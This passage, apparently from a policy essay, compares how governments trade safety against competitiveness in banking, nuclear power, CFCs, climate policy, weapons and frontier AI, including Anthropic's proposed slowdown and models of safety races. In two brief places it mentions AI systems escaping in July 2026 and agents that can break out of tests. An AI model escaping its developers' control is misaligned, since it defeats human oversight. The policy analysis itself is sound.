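Legislators can also shift the acceptable range by changing a regulator's mandate. Before the 2008 crisis, Britain's financial regulator had to consider the country's competitiveness. Parliament removed that duty in 2012, when many people blamed light regulation for the crisis. In 2023, it brought competitiveness back in a stronger form, as a secondary objective.

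A bank that dislikes a strict rule can now argue that the regulator is neglecting a statutory objective, and members of Parliament can demand an explanation. In Singer's terms, B moves towards laxer rules. It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, because competitiveness also influenced the Basel delay, which the regulator says the objective didn't cover. The regulator may have faced the same pressure under the old mandate.

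The United States went in the opposite direction with nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own engineers, were accusing it of playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

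A regulator that doesn't have to promote an industry can impose a costly rule without working against part of its own mandate. But attitudes didn't change immediately when the United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion, since many of the same people went on regulating the same companies. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry concluded that some of the old promotional outlook had survived in the new agency.

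Separation can also cause the opposite problem, excessive caution. A safety regulator gets blamed for accidents but rarely for useful plants that never get built, so it may demand safety measures that cost more than they are worth. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement to include regulating in a way that does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. As in Britain, legislators restored some concern for the industry long after the disaster that had made them cautious.

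### AI authorities with two jobs

Several governments have given the same organisation, or the same ministry, responsibility for both AI safety and the success of the AI industry.

| Authority | Safety role | Connection with promotion | Can it compel developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models for security risks | Its 2025 brief includes opposing burdensome foreign rules on American AI | No |
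| EU AI Office | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models | Also supports AI research and adoption | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and studies safeguards | Belongs to the ministry that promotes AI | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Reviews generative AI services offered to the public | Its 2023 rules give equal weight to development and security | Yes |

The American and British bodies are formally most like the old Atomic Energy Commission, but neither can block a model, so their divided loyalties can't directly weaken a rule. Those loyalties could still affect which dangers the testers look for and how bluntly they report them. Divided loyalties matter more in the EU and China, where officials can impose real burdens on developers. The EU AI Office, for example, is part of the European Commission, which also proposed postponing the duties on high-risk AI.

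California more clearly separates regulating AI companies from promoting them. Neither the emergency services office that receives incident reports under SB 53 nor the attorney general who enforces the law has the job of helping AI companies grow, although the governor who signed it plainly wants those companies to grow.

Splitting an authority into a promoter and a regulator has a bigger disadvantage in AI than it had in nuclear power. Much of the expertise is in the companies, and a government has few people who can evaluate a frontier model. If it divides them between the two bodies, the regulator may not be able to judge what companies tell it. A government might do better to keep its technical staff together and let someone with no duty to promote AI decide whether a model is safe enough.

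### Where the banking comparison fails

Singer's model assumes a regulator that can write binding rules and has some freedom in how it does so. The United States has no such regulator for frontier AI. The White House negotiated its Accord directly with the companies, so the president's views matter more than they would in banking. There is also no specialised agency trying to protect its independence by looking for a rule that both voters and companies can accept.

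Point A also works differently for AI. Banking crises come often enough that voters and officials remember what one is like, and a country usually recovers. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and the escapes of July 2026 seem to have changed few minds. If only a disaster can move A, a regulator that waits for political permission could get it too late, because the first disaster may be very large. AI regulators would then need another way to justify a strict rule, such as a legal duty to act on test results.

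Bank regulators could also agree on a numerical standard, the capital ratio. It is a crude measure of safety, and banks have found many ways to make theirs look better, but it lets a regulator in London compare a Japanese bank with an American one. No comparable figure exists for the safety of an AI model, so two governments could promise to be equally strict and still disagree about whether either had kept its promise.

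The threat behind the 1988 Accord would also be weaker for AI. American officials could refuse a Japanese bank a licence to operate in New York, but a Chinese developer needs no licence to publish an open-weight model, which American companies can download the same day. The United States could ban those companies from using the model and keep out Chinese AI services, but it couldn't stop customers in other countries from choosing the Chinese product over a slower or more expensive American one.

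## Firms that gain or lose from the stricter rule

If the United States banned Chinese open-weight models, American developers of competing models would gain customers, but American companies that had built products on the free Chinese models would have to pay for a replacement. Most safety rules similarly help some of a country's firms and hurt others, so the total national loss does not reliably predict how firms will react.

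Suppose a rule costs a country $1 billion a year overall. One group of producers loses $3 billion, another gains $2.5 billion because it sells the safer product, and 50 million households each pay $10 more. Few people will write to a politician about $10, but both groups of producers will hire lobbyists. If the producers that gain are foreign, ministers will hear mostly from the losers. In the ozone negotiations, the American and British governments each took a position close to that of their largest CFC producer.

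### DuPont before 1986

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the company went from opposing limits on CFCs to supporting them. At first DuPont asked politicians to wait two or three years for more research. It warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

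In 1975, before the United States banned CFCs in aerosols, Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them in its sprays. Other customers followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. After the ban, producers had more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation. By one estimate, American producers lost 20% of the global market because of the ban, while European producers such as ICI went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

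This competitive loss from a unilateral measure changed DuPont's interests. The company now had less profit to protect, and another US-only rule would give its European competitors a further advantage.

DuPont and other manufacturers shelved their research on substitutes in the early 1980s. DuPont's scientists had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and new scientific forecasts of much less ozone loss had made regulation seem less likely.

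### The change of position

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 revived the threat of regulation. By 1986 EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. In June of that year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began their own review. CFC use was growing again, and they found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested.

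Steed and the head of the industry's lobbying group also believed strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont's managers accepted a recommendation to hold production at its existing level, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits.

The company also had commercial reasons. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. They were harder to make, so fewer companies would compete. At five times the price, selling only 40% as much would double its revenue, although its costs would also rise. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so manufacturers could tolerate the higher price. But nobody would buy the substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs.

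DuPont still wanted a transition over 20 to 30 years, whereas the EPA wanted ten. The company supported the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut as an alternative to stricter American rules, and only after American officials had assured it that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

The State Department drew up its principles for the treaty two months after DuPont's announcement. By then DuPont had stopped being the most powerful domestic opponent of a treaty, but it didn't create the American position, since EPA officials had been pressing for deep cuts before the announcement.

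### ICI's slower switch

ICI had kept the aerosol business that DuPont had lost, so it had more to lose from a freeze. European producers distrusted DuPont's motives. They reluctantly accepted limits on world production, but only if the limits allowed some growth.

In the long run, though, ICI could also make and sell substitutes. When DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, ICI's Mike Harris said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear. The European Community agreed to a ban a year later. The two companies had similar long-term interests but different short-term ones, which may be why they changed sides at different times.

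### What the record can't settle

DuPont maintained that it had followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect in the week the company decided to stop making CFCs. The timing supports his account, because DuPont announced the decision less than a week after a scientific panel blamed CFCs for ozone loss. The decision also kept the promise DuPont had made in the 1970s.

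Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers had in effect made the decision in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole. If so, they did not need to discuss money in 1988, because they already understood the commercial case. They also knew that the panel's findings would soon bring tighter rules.

The science, the threat of regulation and the hope of profit all favoured DuPont's decision, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. A better test is how DuPont responded when stricter protection would have cost it money. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, CFC substitutes that still damage ozone but do so less, DuPont objected, though by 1991 it had accepted limits on the worst of them. Its objection looks self-interested, but DuPont also had a reasonable argument that without HCFCs many customers would keep using CFCs for longer.

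The new business was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies, its most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their production so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. Congress restricted HCFCs and taxed the windfall profits that CFC producers could make as supplies ran short. A firm that supports a rule because it expects a new market risks the government later taxing its profits or restricting the new product.

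### Winners and losers in climate policy

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2018) argues that conflict inside countries explains weak climate policy better than free-riding, the explanation economists often give. A country free-rides when it leaves emissions cuts to others because it would pay the whole cost of its own cuts but share the benefit with the world. Conflict inside a country arises because climate policy helps some groups and hurts others. A carbon price, for example, threatens coal companies and their workers but helps firms that build wind farms. On this view, policy depends on which side has more power at home.

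If free-riding were the main obstacle to climate policy, we would expect governments to match one another's efforts and to do little without an agreement to restrain free-riders. A review of quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites found little support for either prediction. The European Union, for instance, started its carbon market in 2005, four years after President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Voters don't seem to insist on reciprocity either. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in 26 countries and found little enthusiasm for reciprocity.

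Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, reply that standard models of free-riding make neither prediction, so these tests can't count against the models. For example, suppose each tonne of avoided emissions is worth 10 cents to every million people on earth. A selfish government with 50 million citizens should then make every cut that costs less than $5 a tonne, and one with 500 million should make every cut that costs less than $50. Both would cut emissions without a treaty, and neither would need to match the other's cuts. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, stood by their conclusion.

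The example also implies that larger countries should have higher carbon prices, which suggests a better test. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) derives this result formally and compares it with carbon prices in 2020. It finds no such pattern, even after allowing for differences in income and expected climate damage. For example, Sweden has one of the world's highest carbon taxes, while the United States, with over thirty times as many people, has no national carbon price.

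This is stronger evidence for Aklin and Mildenberger's view than their own tests, but governments also cut emissions through subsidies and technical standards, which a carbon price doesn't measure. The finding also shows only that something other than free-riding is important, not that domestic conflict is. Schmidt and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2020 survey of experts involved in the United Nations climate talks and scientific assessments. The experts rated opposition from special interests as the most important obstacle, and fewer of them gave a high rating to free-riding than to most of the other obstacles.

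*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* reports that other countries' pledges under the Paris climate agreement are 2.5 to 10.8 times the size of the American ones, and interprets this as a sign that American pledges may lead other countries to make their own. But the rest of the world emits around seven times as much as the United States, so countries acting independently could produce a similar ratio.

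Foreign competition can matter a great deal even if free-riding matters little. A steelmaker that expects to lose orders to a foreign rival will oppose a carbon price whether or not ministers care about the rival's emissions. Schmidt and colleagues list fears of losing business to foreign rivals among the explanations that remain. They suggest that a charge on carbon-intensive imports would suit this problem, whereas free-riding might call for trade sanctions. In the accounting rule, the dispute is mostly about whether rivals affect policy through e (the share of the danger a rule removes) or C (the rule's cost).

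*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports experiments in ten high-emission countries, in which only unconditional pledges increased public support abroad for climate action. An offer to slow AI only if China does the same may therefore win over few Chinese citizens, though it could still persuade Chinese officials.

### Why AI companies asked for a slower pace

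In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic's main American rivals backed Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown, even though it would restrict the product their companies sell.

There is good evidence that the concern is sincere. Days before Amodei's essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Amodei had asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model, which gives competitors a chance to gain ground. Even *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a critical essay, accepts that Amodei believes what he says.

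But Karpf thinks commercial ambition comes first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He notes that the company was winning the race it proposed to slow, and that it wanted the government to require tests and audits it already ran. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that heavy rules would crush new companies that can't afford to comply. A slower race might also save the leaders money. Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggests that spending billions to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch.

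The critics also doubt that the evaluators Amodei wants inside each company would be independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf argues that evaluators on ordinary salaries would soon apply for jobs at the companies they were checking. He says banks tolerate resident supervisors only because the government requires them.

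Amodei's November proposals partly answer this last objection. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a blog post hostile to the plan, government agencies or organisations they license would test new models, and the government could block both training and release. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would take a considerable risk by asking the government for that power, because it could be the first company blocked.

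The effect on competition depends on how a rule works. A fixed compliance cost protects large companies unless the rule exempts small ones, because a $20 million annual bill is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but ruinous for one with $30 million. A limit on capability helps companies that are behind, because they can catch up once the leader reaches the limit. Officials can examine these effects without first deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

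Unlike DuPont, which expected to sell a more profitable substitute, Anthropic has no safer technology ready to replace its frontier models. It could still profit if customers came to prefer models that had passed an audit.

President Trump rejected the slowdown even though the leading companies had asked for it, so a government's position doesn't always follow that of its largest firms. Foreign governments may also see a rival's commercial interest behind the proposal, as Europeans did when DuPont changed sides. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

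### Playing governments against each other

A company that dislikes a rule can also threaten to leave the market. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a sequence of choices. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or try to evade the rule. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, and the companies can respond by leaving.

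Whether a company leaves a country over a stricter rule depends heavily on the size of the market. If adapting a model to local rules costs $300 million, a company will abandon a country where it would otherwise earn $200 million, but not one where it would earn $2 billion. A company that intends to stay still has a reason to threaten to leave, and the government may not know enough about its costs to tell whether the threat is real. Google gave up its search engine in China over censorship. Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

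Bargaining is harder for governments when several want the same investment. Companies can move work to the country with the lightest rules (regulatory arbitrage) or use the possibility of moving to weaken the rules at home. Lancieri and colleagues say that the French developer Mistral partly succeeded in shaping EU policy this way. They see President Trump's January 2025 order removing AI safety requirements as an invitation to companies to move to the United States, which makes strict rules elsewhere harder to keep.

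Arbitrage has a cost for companies too. If countries' rules diverge too far, a developer may need a separate product for each market, and it may then prefer a common standard. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to cooperate selectively and otherwise regulate independently. They also warn that companies might secure a common standard by persuading every government to adopt weak rules. Their framework identifies possible threats but doesn't estimate how often companies carry them out.

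### Paying firms to accept the rule

A government can reduce opposition by compensating the firms that would lose, as the EU did when it gave vulnerable industries free carbon permits. Compensation moves some of the safety cost from firms to taxpayers, who are less likely to organise against it.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) proposes tax credits for AI safety research. Arbel models them on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax incentive to work on rare diseases and led to hundreds of approved treatments. Those companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI companies need a similar incentive. He says OpenAI promised one safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1% or 2%.

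In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that such a credit suits a country worried about China because it makes safety research profitable without making other AI research less profitable. The credit wouldn't slow American developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, faster safety research also makes joint pacing more attractive.

The main difficulty with a tax credit for safety research is telling that research from ordinary product development, since models often score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. With a 20% credit, a company could relabel $500 million of existing work as safety research and collect $100 million without changing anything. Arbel argues that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make little sense because companies already have every incentive to improve capability, but relabeling wouldn't require an elaborate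 scheme. Limiting the credit to spending above an earlier level would help, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

Arbel also suggests a credit for customers, perhaps 10% of what they spend on AI models with a safety certificate. Foreign models could qualify too, so the credit would encourage safety abroad and wouldn't put American developers at a disadvantage at home. Federal agencies could also favour safer developers when they award contracts. Both measures need a reliable certificate, but there is no agreed test yet of whether a frontier model is safe.

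### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Governments could instead subsidise computing power, which developers need for both safety and performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, show that this can make a disaster more or less likely. In their model, competing developers buy computing power and divide it between the two uses:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

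safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the chance that a developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The last term, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. The more capable a developer's system is compared with its rivals', the more likely the developer is to win the race, but a disaster ruins everyone.

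When developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and two identical developers each start with odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding a disaster. A subsidy leads both to buy four times as much computing, which they divide in the same proportions as before. Their performance doubles, and the effect on safety depends on whether θ is below or above 1.

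| | Each developer's odds of avoiding disaster | Chance that neither causes one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 9 to 1 | 81% |
| After, if θ = 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 86% |
| After, if θ = 1 | 9 to 1 | 81% |
| After, if θ = 1.5 | 6.4 to 1 | 75% |

In the full model, developers can also change how they split their computing, but the dividing line stays the same. Jensen and colleagues found this by solving many versions of the model by computer, so the result is well tested but not mathematically proven.

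Subsidising only one developer is also risky. A very large subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But that would create the dominant company that Amodei's critics fear. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk of disaster, even if it goes to a somewhat more cautious developer, because the others may neglect safety to keep up. If those others are Chinese, an American subsidy could reduce safety in China, where American regulators have no authority.

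Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, which is mildly encouraging. But keeping a chatbot polite is much easier than controlling agents that can break out of a test. A government could avoid relying on a guess about θ by subsidising only the computing that developers use for safety research. It would then have to check how they used it, since the same chips can train a more capable model.

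## When the cost is military strength

Safety rules for companies reduce a country's sales and jobs, and economists can at least estimate those losses afterwards. A rule that weakens the armed forces lowers the country's chance of winning a war that may never happen. Suppose that losing a war would cost the country $5 trillion, and that giving up a weapon makes defeat one percentage point more likely. The expected cost of giving it up is then $50 billion. But one officer might estimate the increase at 0.1 points, which makes the expected cost $5 billion, and another at 3 points, which makes it $150 billion. Peacetime experience is unlikely to show which of them is right.

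If a safety measure weakens a country's military, a hostile government may attack, which is a greater danger than losing orders to a foreign steelmaker. A hostile government also has good reason to hide weapons it has promised to destroy, because they are most useful against a country that has kept its own promise. The best-informed advice on giving up a weapon usually comes from the military service that would have to fight without it. Its officers would take the casualties if the weapon turned out to matter, so they have reason to give the military loss more weight than a danger to civilians.

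Despite these reasons to refuse a safety measure, the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same.

### Biological weapons in 1969

In April 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of them to grow. The Vietnam War had already increased public hostility to these weapons (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). The biologist Matthew Meselson was also sending studies to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, and arguing that biological weapons were highly risky and of limited use.

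In October the staff of the National Security Council summarised the choices. The United States could keep a full biological arsenal, keep only agents that disable people without killing them, continue research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence alone. Laird's office recommended the last option, and every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers.

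The staff's reasons were largely military. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict its effects well or confine them to the target. Retaliation would also be slow, because the government would have to notice that an outbreak was an attack, deliver its own agent and wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. The weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. The staff concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility". The stocks also decayed, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year.

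On 25 November Nixon renounced all biological warfare, including agents meant only to disable. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) confined the programme to defensive research and required the defence secretary to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. It also committed the United States to the principles of a British draft treaty, but the renunciation didn't depend on any other country signing a treaty.

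The nuclear deterrent made it easier for the United States to give up biological weapons, but Nixon's decision on chemical weapons suggests it wouldn't have been enough if the armed forces had seen a good use for biological ones. In the same memorandum, he kept chemical weapons for retaliation, although some officials had argued that the nuclear deterrent was enough to prevent a chemical attack too. Chemical weapons had a clearer use in battle. They act fast, and a country that replied in kind could force the attacker's troops to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing. The Soviet Union was also ahead in chemical warfare in Europe.

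Some soldiers did see a military use for biological weapons. In 1964 a retired general who had led the American programme claimed that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. Nixon's officials also had a political motive to call the weapons useless, since giving them up would be popular. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson couldn't have achieved it. Still, the October summary was top secret, so it is better evidence of what officials believed than a speech would be. The Joint Chiefs weren't enthusiastic about the related toxin weapons either. Although the stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of lethal botulinum toxin, the Chiefs thought only a disabling toxin deserved further research. Nixon gave up toxins in February 1970.

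Compliance was poor on both sides. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly ran a large programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its military sites at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler suggests that such revelations, together with defensive research that left room to study offensive uses, led Soviet officials to suspect that the American programme had never ended.

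Even so, the United States didn't rebuild its biological arsenal when it learned of the Soviet one. A rival gains little by secretly keeping a weapon that isn't very useful, so a country can give up such a weapon even if it can't inspect its rivals. The decision is harder when the military wants the weapon.

### The explosive in the W88 warhead

In 1983 the US Navy had to choose an explosive for the W88, the nuclear warhead of its new Trident II missile. Such a warhead uses ordinary chemical explosive to compress its plutonium. If an accident sets off that explosive, it can scatter plutonium over about a hundred square kilometres even without a nuclear explosion, and the cleanup could cost more than half a billion dollars.

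"Insensitive" explosive, a safer substitute for the conventional explosive in nuclear warheads, had been in the American arsenal since 1979. Conventional explosive could detonate in a collision at about 100 miles an hour, whereas insensitive explosive needed about 1,200. But a pound of it had only two-thirds of the energy, so a warhead needed more of it and became heavier and larger. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), by a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, describes three ways the Navy could have accommodated the safer warhead: put seven warheads on each missile instead of eight, accept perhaps 10% less range, or make each warhead's nuclear explosion modestly smaller.

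The Navy chose conventional explosive. It wanted the missile's full range with all eight warheads, and technical advisers judged the safety gain from the alternative to be almost insignificant because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. The decision was defensible on the evidence available in 1983. A longer range gives a submarine more ocean to hide in, and it has to stay hidden to work as a deterrent.

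By 1990, faster computers could model an accidental detonation in three dimensions, and the results showed that earlier models had underestimated the danger for some warheads. To fit inside a submarine, the Trident II carried its warheads around the third-stage motor, which burned a propellant that could itself detonate. If the Navy dropped a missile while loading it, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the warheads. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney told reporters that the W88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed", according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

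Some of the remedies would have reduced military strength only slightly. A propellant that was much harder to detonate would have shortened the missile's maximum range by less than 4%. The Navy could also have loaded each missile before attaching its warheads, which would have removed the worry about loading accidents without changing the design.

Drell's panel recommended a national policy review rather than an immediate redesign. The review would compare the danger with the cost, the delay and the loss of performance. The panel also pointed out that the loss of performance might soon disappear. If an arms treaty reduced the number of warheads on each missile, a Trident with all the safer components could fly farther than the existing one.

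The panel was more critical of who judged the risk. The committee responsible for nuclear weapons safety consisted of senior officers and officials from the departments that developed and operated the weapons. By law, its chairman had to be a serving general or admiral. In 1990 he was a one-star rear admiral, and some of the members outranked him. The panel described his conflict of interest as "career threatening". It wanted a civilian to be eligible for the post and proposed teams of independent critics who could take unresolved objections to the secretaries of defence and energy.

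The short-range missiles on American bombers show what can happen without such a route. From 1974, people repeatedly warned that a fire or runway crash could scatter the missiles' plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Air Force kept the missiles on alert aircraft until June 1990, when Cheney had them removed after the concerns became public.

The W88 never got a safer explosive. Fitting modern safety features to the Trident and Minuteman warheads would have taken 10 to 20 nuclear tests, according to one 1991 estimate, and the United States carried out its last test in September 1992. In 2021, the government began replacing the W88's aging explosive with new explosive of the same conventional type. By then treaty limits had cut the average load to four or five warheads per missile, so the Navy no longer needed the performance that had justified choosing conventional explosive in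 1983.

The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, concluded in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995) that most of the Drell panel's concerns had been resolved across the arsenal, largely because the government had retired older weapons. Retiring them was an easy way to improve safety once the Cold War had ended and the armed forces had weapons to spare.

### Why the United States stayed out of the landmine ban

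An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or catches a tripwire, and it may still explode decades after the war. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans member countries from using, making, storing or transferring such mines. Unlike biological weapons in 1969, mines had a military use that commanders could describe precisely. They slow an attacking army and steer it to where the defenders can hit it hardest.

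President Clinton supported a ban in principle. In 1996, he promised to destroy more than four million mines that lacked a self-destruct mechanism, but he reserved the right to use mines in Korea until the threat of invasion ended or alternatives became available (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). American officials demanded the same exception in the treaty talks. The United States had 37,000 troops in South Korea (White House, *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea*, 1997). It also wanted to keep a system that scattered small anti-personnel devices around anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing them. According to the White House's *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997), the treaty would have banned this system too.

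When the treaty talks failed to satisfy him, Clinton (1997) ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives to landmines by 2003, and by 2006 for Korea. Near the end of his presidency, he reported that the government had budgeted $970 million for the search and had destroyed 3.3 million mines. He still aimed to join the treaty in 2006, but only if "suitable options" preserved the forces' fighting ability and the troops' safety.

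Clinton's dates were only targets, unlike the deadline Congress had set for PCBs. The Pentagon wanted to keep the mines, and it would have a large say in whether an alternative was suitable. President George W. Bush dropped the goal of joining the treaty in 2004. President Obama revived it ten years later, with a ban on producing mines and another study of alternatives, as Just Security reported.

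American policy then changed with each administration. In 2020 President Trump cancelled Obama's limits on using mines outside Korea. The White House said he did so because the Pentagon had determined that the limits could leave American forces at a "severe disadvantage". President Biden restored similar limits in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*). Two years later, with Russia advancing in Ukraine, he approved sending anti-personnel mines to the Ukrainians. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) quotes his defence secretary as saying that the Ukrainians needed something to slow the Russians down.

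Trump reversed Biden's policy in turn. In a memorandum of 2 December 2025, Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2025), removed the geographic limits on mines and let regional commanders authorise their use in major conflicts or other exceptional circumstances. He also ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, and his interim rules apply until he signs one.

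Hegseth kept one restriction, which allows American forces to use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. This removes much of the long-term danger to civilians and barely limits commanders, because few battles need the same minefield for months. The restriction has survived, while the part of the policy that limits the military more has changed four times since 2014.

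### Finland, Poland and the Baltic states

More than 160 countries did accept the ban. Most of them didn't expect an invasion, so joining did little to weaken them militarily. Finland and Poland, which both border Russia, were the last members of the European Union to join, in 2012. Finland then destroyed its stocks.

Russia, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and has used enormous numbers of mines there. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025 (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). These five withdrawals were the treaty's first. The Finnish government cited its defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment" (Finnish Foreign Ministry, *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal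 from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025).

The treaty's terms encouraged these countries to leave early. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but not while it is at war. Ukraine tried to "suspend" the treaty in July 2025, and the other members replied that the treaty didn't allow it. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while still at peace, perhaps years before it knows whether it will need mines. A clause that let members under attack use mines might have kept some of the five countries in, although it would have weakened the ban in the wars where armies use mines most.

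Rearming also takes time. Finland plans to buy a million mines for about €100 million and wants to be making them at home by 2028, according to the Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. Many allies that might have sold it mines are still bound by the treaty. ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026) reported in October that Poland had announced plans in March 2026 for 14.7 million mines, which campaigners say would give it one of the world's largest stocks. The campaigners were asking foreign governments to persuade Finland and Poland to stop before production began.

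Nothing suggests that the five governments had come to think mines were safer. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Where the victims' status was known, 84% were civilians. But most victims were in places such as Myanmar and Syria. When Finland joined the ban, it was mainly helping to protect people in other countries, and it gave up a weapon it didn't expect to need. Once the ban became a greater military disadvantage, it had little benefit at home to offset that. Finland's own minefields would endanger Finns only after a war, and a Finnish colonel told reporters that the army would record where it laid the mines and clear them afterwards.

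Countries with a nearby enemy don't always leave the treaty. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. Some delegations at the treaty's 2025 meeting denied that mines have any military value worth the harm they do. If they are right, the five countries that left gained very little by giving up a humanitarian rule, though probably only a war would show whether they are right.

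### The Pentagon's choice of speed

Military AI involves the same trade-off, but safety here mostly requires time to test a system, understand its errors and correct them. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Department of War (2026) that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, but Hegseth didn't define the term or say how much imperfection was acceptable.

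The memorandum was one of three that set out the department's new approach that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It contains several orders that put the principle into practice:

- Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the department within 30 days of public release.
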